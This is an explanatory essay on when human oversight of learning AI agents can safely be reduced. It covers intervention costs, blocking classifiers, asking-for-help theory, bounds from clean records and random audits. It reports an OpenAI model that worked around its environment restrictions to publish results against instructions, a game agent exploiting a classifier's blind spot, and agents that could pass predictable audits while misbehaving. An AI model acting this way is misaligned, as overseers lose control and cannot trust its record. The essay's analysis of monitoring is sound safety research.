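Teaching is worthwhile if it saves more time later than it takes now. Suppose a lesson takes 6 minutes, each repeated correction takes 2, and the lesson prevents the repeat in 70% of later tasks. It then saves an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 minutes per task. After four tasks it has saved 5.6 minutes, slightly less than it took, and at the fifth the total reaches 7. In general,

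net saving = *n* × *p* × *c* − *L*,

where *n* is the number of later tasks in which the mistake would otherwise recur, *p* is the share of repeats that the lesson prevents, *c* is the cost of a repeat and *L* is the cost of the lesson.

The 70% may be too high. In Zhou and colleagues' test of real corrections, giving agents all the written rules prevented only about a third of the violations. At that rate, the lesson saves about 0.7 minutes per task, and the person who gives it recovers the time spent on it at the ninth task.

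The time lost to each repeated mistake matters even more. Two minutes covers only the correction itself, but in the January example each intervention took 9 minutes, including switching and diagnosis. Preventing 70% of those saves 6.3 minutes per task, so the lesson makes up for the time it took as soon as the mistake would have recurred once.

When a mistake is rare, the user takes much longer to recover the time spent on a lesson. If the 2-minute mistake would recur in only one task in ten, the saving falls to 0.14 minutes per task, and the user recovers the time at the 43rd task. Maintaining the instructions also delays the return. If it takes 0.4 minutes per task, the original saving falls from 1.4 minutes to 1, and the user recovers the time at the sixth task. If five colleagues do the same work and share the rule, together they recover the time after one task each.

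These figures count only the user's time. If repeating a mistake could delete a customer's data, she should teach the agent the lesson right away, even if the mistake is rare.

### Dense feedback early, or sparse feedback throughout?

Early lessons save more time because they can help with more tasks. If the mistake would recur in 100 later tasks, the 6-minute lesson saves a net 134 minutes. If it would recur in only four, the lesson takes 0.4 minutes more than it saves. This is the main argument for giving an agent dense feedback at the start. It fits Mehri and colleagues' simulations, in which the benefit of memory grew fastest over the first five sessions.

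The argument for sparse feedback is that a new user doesn't yet know which mistakes will come back. Suppose an agent makes ten different mistakes in its first week. Three would each recur in 20 later tasks, and the other seven would never recur. With the same costs as before, and leaving out the initial corrections, the user could follow one of three approaches:

| Approach | Time if three mistakes recur | Time if all ten recur |
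|---|---|---|
| Correct every repeat but never teach | 120 min | 400 min |
| Teach a lesson for every mistake at once | 96 min | 180 min |
| Teach only when a mistake recurs for the first time | 58 min | 194 min |

Teaching the agent about a mistake only once it repeats saves 38 minutes over teaching everything if only three of the ten mistakes recur, and takes just 14 minutes longer if all ten do. It's therefore a good default for mistakes that are quick to repair. But the user has to notice the repeat, and the review studies suggest that she often won't.

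A robot that learns from takeovers needs a different feedback schedule, because it can't practise a task until it has learned roughly how to do it. In Zhao and colleagues' procedure, operators give frequent feedback at first and only occasional feedback after a few attempts.

### Losing skill and attention when interventions are rare

If an agent learns from corrections, its user has less to correct but also gets less practice at correcting it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise her argument, automating routine work can leave people as supervisors while giving them less of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails.

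Attention suffers as well. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people detected fewer problems the longer they watched and the rarer the problems became. People also check an automated system less as it becomes more reliable.

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of this within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is no more than suggestive. It is consistent with Anthropic's test, in which people who had already answered many prompts were less likely to refuse a dangerous one.

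A user's loss of attention can cancel much of an agent's improvement. Suppose an agent's faults fall from 20 to 4 per 100 tasks, but the share its user catches drops from 80% to 20%. She then intervenes 0.8 times per 100 tasks instead of 16, a drop of 95%, but the faults she misses fall only from 4 to 3.2.

The evidence for a loss of skill is weaker. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that generating everything with AI was making their own coding skills rusty. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents initially did better at completing tasks but understood the code less well. Neither result shows that people lose skills they already had. To establish that, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a long period of using agents.

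Losing skill would matter because skill seems to help people catch errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice supervising an agent may not make up for less practice programming.

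## Can an agent need less help over time and stay safe?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns that an action is bad by trying it. That is tolerable in ARMADA's experiments, where someone can put the marbles back in the cup, but nobody can undo a car crash or a leak of customer data. To prevent such harm, someone has to block the action or give the agent better advice before it acts. The burden on the user falls only if that person can eventually supervise less, and she needs a way to know when it is safe to do so.

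### Handing the blocking to a classifier

One approach is to have a program learn when a person would step in. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari video games, in each of which they declared one event a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The method has four steps:

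1. The agent plays a slowed-down game, and a person sees each action before it takes effect.
2. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
3. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trains on the person's decisions to block or allow.
4. The classifier takes over the blocking for good, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

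Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the classifier providing oversight, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate was 50 times lower than without oversight, but it never reached zero.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to collect than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another through random exploration. It ran along the top of the screen into the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

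People's labeling mistakes also contributed. Saunders and colleagues went back through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the classifier. The average death rate then fell by a factor of 20.

The classifier had to keep running after the person stopped supervising. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, it attempted a catastrophe in about one game in 100, and only the classifier prevented it. The attempts stopped when the researchers switched off both the agent's learning and its random choices. While the agent was still learning, it periodically forgot that the bottom of the screen was off limits, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An agent that retrains on corrections at work could forget earlier lessons in the same way.

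Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to check each observation, and about one in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempt. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate that collecting enough examples would take at least a year.

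So the safer an agent is, the longer someone has to watch it to collect examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the agent look for catastrophes early on, possibly in a simulation, and letting the person take breaks while it is far from danger. Their agents started with no knowledge, but a language model already knows a lot about what is dangerous, so a classifier built on a language model, like the one that replaces Claude Code's approval prompts, should need far fewer examples. It can still miss some dangers, which is a good reason to keep a person on call, as *UniIntervene++* does.

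### Why asking rarely can end in disaster

A person who blocks bad actions has to watch everything. She could do much less if the agent knew when to ask her. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether such an agent can be safe. At each step, it observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, a trusted source that says what it would do in the present situation. If *μₜ* is the chance that the action at step *t* avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, then over *T* steps

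chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether = *μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T.

Small risks at each step lower the product of the safety probabilities much more than their average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. To have a 99% chance, it needs to be about 99.999% safe at each one. The agent never observes these probabilities, because people only find out whether a crash happened, not how likely it was, so it has to learn entirely from the mentor's answers.

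Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the job gets longer. To make this possible, they assume what they call local generalisation, which means that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent does in one situation what the mentor would do in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number.

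Even with this assumption, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help on a fixed share of its steps, however long it works, or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

To see why, suppose the possible situations lie along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the next. The agent works for a million steps and asks the mentor 1,000 questions. It has to guess in the at least 9,000 sections it never asks about, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. With *L* = 1, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

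Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because the worst case can have more sections too. As long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, some arrangement of sections will make the agent fail. So no method of asking can guarantee safety on every possible job while asking questions on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. Real jobs aren't necessarily this bad, since the safe choice usually follows some pattern.

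### When the mentor follows a learnable rule

The outlook is much better if the mentor's choices follow a pattern that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's, called a policy class, but doesn't know which rule is hers.

The VC dimension is one measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of two actions is produced by some rule in the class. Take rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than *d* metres". For a single distance, the agent brakes under some rules and carries on under others. But no rule makes it brake for an obstacle at 50 metres and carry on for one at 10, so the dimension is 1. The positive result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too heavily around borderline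 cases. It also holds for any sequence of situations if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate rule a weight.
2. On a small, random share of steps, it asks the mentor whatever the situation, and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
3. On the other steps, it draws a rule at random, with heavier rules more likely, and finds out which action that rule recommends.
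4. If it has no record of a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action, it asks.
5. Otherwise it takes the action.

The weights keep the agent's disagreements with the mentor rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each disagreement from being very dangerous. Roughly,

extra risk ≤ number of disagreements × *L* × the distance that still counts as similar.

If the agent disagrees with the mentor on 200 steps and each disagreement adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.2%. For a longer job, the agent uses a stricter standard of similarity. The risk per disagreement then shrinks faster than the number of disagreements grows, so the total approaches zero as jobs get longer. The agent also asks questions less often over time, because each answer makes a group of similar situations familiar and the number of such groups is limited.

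### When the agent can't start again

A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, since a robot could avoid most collisions by never moving. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026) extended the theory to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world that their actions can change permanently.

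A choice between two unmarked doors illustrates the difficulty. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. An agent with no help or prior knowledge can't tell which is which, and it gets only one try. Some earlier theory measures how well an agent does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because every action there is equally bad. The extension instead compares the agent with a mentor who started where the agent did and may have gone to Heaven.

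The proof builds the agent in stages:

1. It starts with a standard learning algorithm that gets feedback on every step, and shows that feedback on a random share of steps is enough.
2. It adds a request for help in unfamiliar situations, which makes the agent avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
3. It treats drifting away from the situations that the mentor would have reached as the harm to avoid. An agent that can avoid any harm of this kind stays close to the mentor's path, so it earns nearly as much reward.

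The agent therefore does almost as well as the mentor while its questions become rarer. However, the guarantee takes effect very slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)).

Leaving out constant factors, when *n* = 1 the limit is 10% for a job of 10,000 steps and 1% for a job of 100 million. When *n* = 10, the limit is 53% for a job of a million steps, and reaching 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. An agent might ask less often than the limit allows, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

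### Mentors who get tired

The theory's mentor always answers and always follows the same rule. Real users do neither, and the other assumptions also fit office work badly:

| Assumption | At work |
|---|---|
| The mentor follows one fixed rule | People change their minds, tire and contradict each other |
| The agent knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's | Nobody can list the rules that an experienced programmer might follow |
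| Advice carries over to similar situations | A tiny difference can turn a safe action into a destructive one |
| The agent can measure similarity perfectly | Real detectors, such as ARMADA's, miss some failures |
| The agent observes everything relevant | A colleague may be using the file that the agent is about to delete |

The fixed rule is probably the least realistic of these. In Anthropic's test, people who saw a dangerous command late in a session refused it much less often than those who saw it early. An agent that learned from both groups would learn a mixture of careful and careless decisions. The theory also has the agent ask most often at the beginning, so the mentor has to answer many questions when her answers matter most.

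Safety here means being about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor makes one disastrous decision in 1,000, she has a 63% chance of causing a disaster over 1,000 decisions, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues accept this and say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for that job.

The similarity assumption is less demanding than it looks, but the agent still has to recognize unfamiliar situations. On a Linux computer, "rm -rf build/*" empties a folder of temporary files, but with an extra space before the slash, it also deletes almost everything the user has permission to delete. Plaut and colleagues would reply that a good measure of similarity puts these two commands far apart, and that their agent needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not a full description of the situation. But computing that distance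 reliably requires detecting unfamiliar situations without error, which nobody knows how to do. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee doesn't extend to situations unlike the calibration examples.

### An agent that assumes the worst

An agent can also be cautious without measuring similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers a vast set of models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each from experience. When it acts, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a fixed threshold *β*, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It is more likely to ask its mentor when the mentor's approach might earn much more reward than its own.

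They prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. If *β* is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't have to define the event or even think of it.

For example, an agent might be able to delete a customer database. One of its models matches the real world exactly until someone deletes the database, then predicts no reward ever again. While the database exists, experience can't provide evidence against this model. As long as the agent takes the model into account, it expects the worst possible result from deleting the database, so it does something else or asks for help.

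The amount of pessimism this requires can be extreme:

chance that the agent causes the event ≤ (1 − *β*) ÷ initial probability of the disaster model.

If the agent initially gives the disaster model a probability of one in a million, *β* has to be 0.99999999 to keep the chance below 1%. An agent that pessimistic takes a huge number of imaginary disasters seriously and would probably need its mentor for a very long time. It is also reluctant to try new things, even harmless ones.

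Cohen and Hutter's theory allows for a mentor who tires, provided that one of the agent's models of her describes how she tires. It also doesn't need a measure of similarity. However, nobody can compute this agent's decisions except in very simple worlds. The limit on unprecedented events applies from the agent's first step, but the results on performance and questions hold only in the long run and don't give a number of steps after which questions become rare.

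Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to ask a mentor what she would do rather than have her watch for trouble. She may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even though she would never have started it herself. Approval prompts have the same weakness, since someone may approve a command they would never have typed.

### How many clean tasks are enough?

Since none of these guarantees covers a present-day coding agent or warehouse robot, the decision to reduce oversight has to rest mainly on the agent's record. Suppose each task has the same chance *r* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tasks in a row cause none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives, for large *n*,

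95% upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the true rate were above this bound, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Independent tasks without harm | Harm rate is probably below | Time needed at 10 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |

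A month without a single incident is still compatible with a harm rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly ten harmful tasks in the next 1,000. If one of *n* tasks is harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting "below 1%" takes about 470 tasks instead of 300.

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of hidden defects. If a reviewer catches harmful results at the same rate, 300 tasks that look clean support only the claim that fewer than 2.5% of tasks cause harm.

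If a person blocked two dangerous actions during the 300 tasks, the agent might have caused harm twice without supervision, even though the record shows no harm. A record of supervised work is evidence for reducing supervision only if it counts blocked actions as failures.

For very rare and very serious harm, counting tasks isn't practical, because showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tasks without an incident. Making the harm reversible is usually quicker. If the company has a tested backup that the agent can't reach, a deleted database means an hour's work instead of the loss of the business, so the company can tolerate a much higher rate of deletions.

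### When the count starts again

A clean record applies only to one agent doing one kind of work. If a vendor replaces the underlying model, the 300 clean tasks are evidence about a system that is no longer in use. The new model may well be safer on average, but it can fail in ways the old one didn't.

Retraining on corrections raises the same problem in a milder form. As Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent continued to learn, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Cursor releases new versions as often as every five hours. At that pace, it would have to check 100 tasks a minute to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each version using only that version's record. After a small change, such as one new written rule, it seems reasonable to count some of the old evidence, but how much is a matter of judgment.

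Each new kind of task also needs its own count of successes. Suppose 3 of the 300 clean tasks were database migrations and the rest were bug fixes. Three successes support only the claim that the failure rate for migrations is below 63%, so a user who relaxes her oversight of everything is trusting the agent with migrations because it did well on bug fixes.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which experience with earlier models was an unreliable guide to how a new one would behave. The company had given a limited group of staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction in their working environment, but the new one often kept trying. In one evaluation, the researchers had told it to report its results only on the company's internal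 chat, while the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public site. After about an hour, the model found a way around the restrictions and published them.

OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught this behaviour, and some of its controls checked only one action at a time. Over a long run, each action can look acceptable while the actions together get around a rule. The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has checked it.

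OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The pause is good evidence that limited, monitored use can reveal problems that tests miss. The evidence that the repaired system is safe is weaker. The replays covered kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, so they couldn't show how the monitor would handle new ones. OpenAI also didn't publish how many tasks the model completed after access resumed, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on its harm rate. The company has since been adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less, and each adjustment makes the earlier record a little less relevant.

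### What random audits add

Once a user stops watching an agent, her intervention rate no longer contains much information about its faults. A random audit replaces some of it. Someone picks a fixed share of the tasks by chance and checks them thoroughly, whether or not anything looks wrong. If she audits a share *a* of *N* tasks and finds no harm,

95% upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3/(*aN*).

Auditing 5% of 6,000 tasks means 300 checks, enough to support a claim of "below 1%". At 10 minutes each, the checks take 50 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for reviewing every task. Because the tasks are picked at random, the result also applies to the other 5,700. If the user checked only the tasks that looked suspicious or that the agent flagged, she would learn little about the rest.

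Plaut and colleagues' algorithm includes something similar. The agent asks its mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and also on randomly chosen steps, including ones where it would otherwise have acted with confidence. The answers on those random steps can reveal that the agent has been following the wrong rule in familiar situations, which it would miss if it asked only when in doubt. The share of random questions can shrink for longer jobs, but it doesn't reach zero.

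Rare, risky tasks need a higher audit rate. If 60 of the 6,000 tasks are database migrations, a 5% audit will check only about three of them. Auditing all 60 adds less than ten hours and, if they are all clean, supports an error rate below 5% for migrations. The auditors need checking too. A manager can slip in some results with known errors and count how many the auditors find. If they catch 80%, the 300 clean audits support an error rate below 1.25% instead of below 1%.

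The agent shouldn't be able to predict which tasks someone will audit. Training can give an agent an incentive to avoid interruption, and an agent that could predict audits could pass them all while behaving badly on other tasks.

Audits measure harm after it has happened. At a 5% audit rate, an average of 19 harmful tasks go unchecked before an auditor finds one. That may be acceptable for clumsy code or a badly worded report. But someone or something still has to check payments, deletions and other irreversible actions before the agent carries them out.
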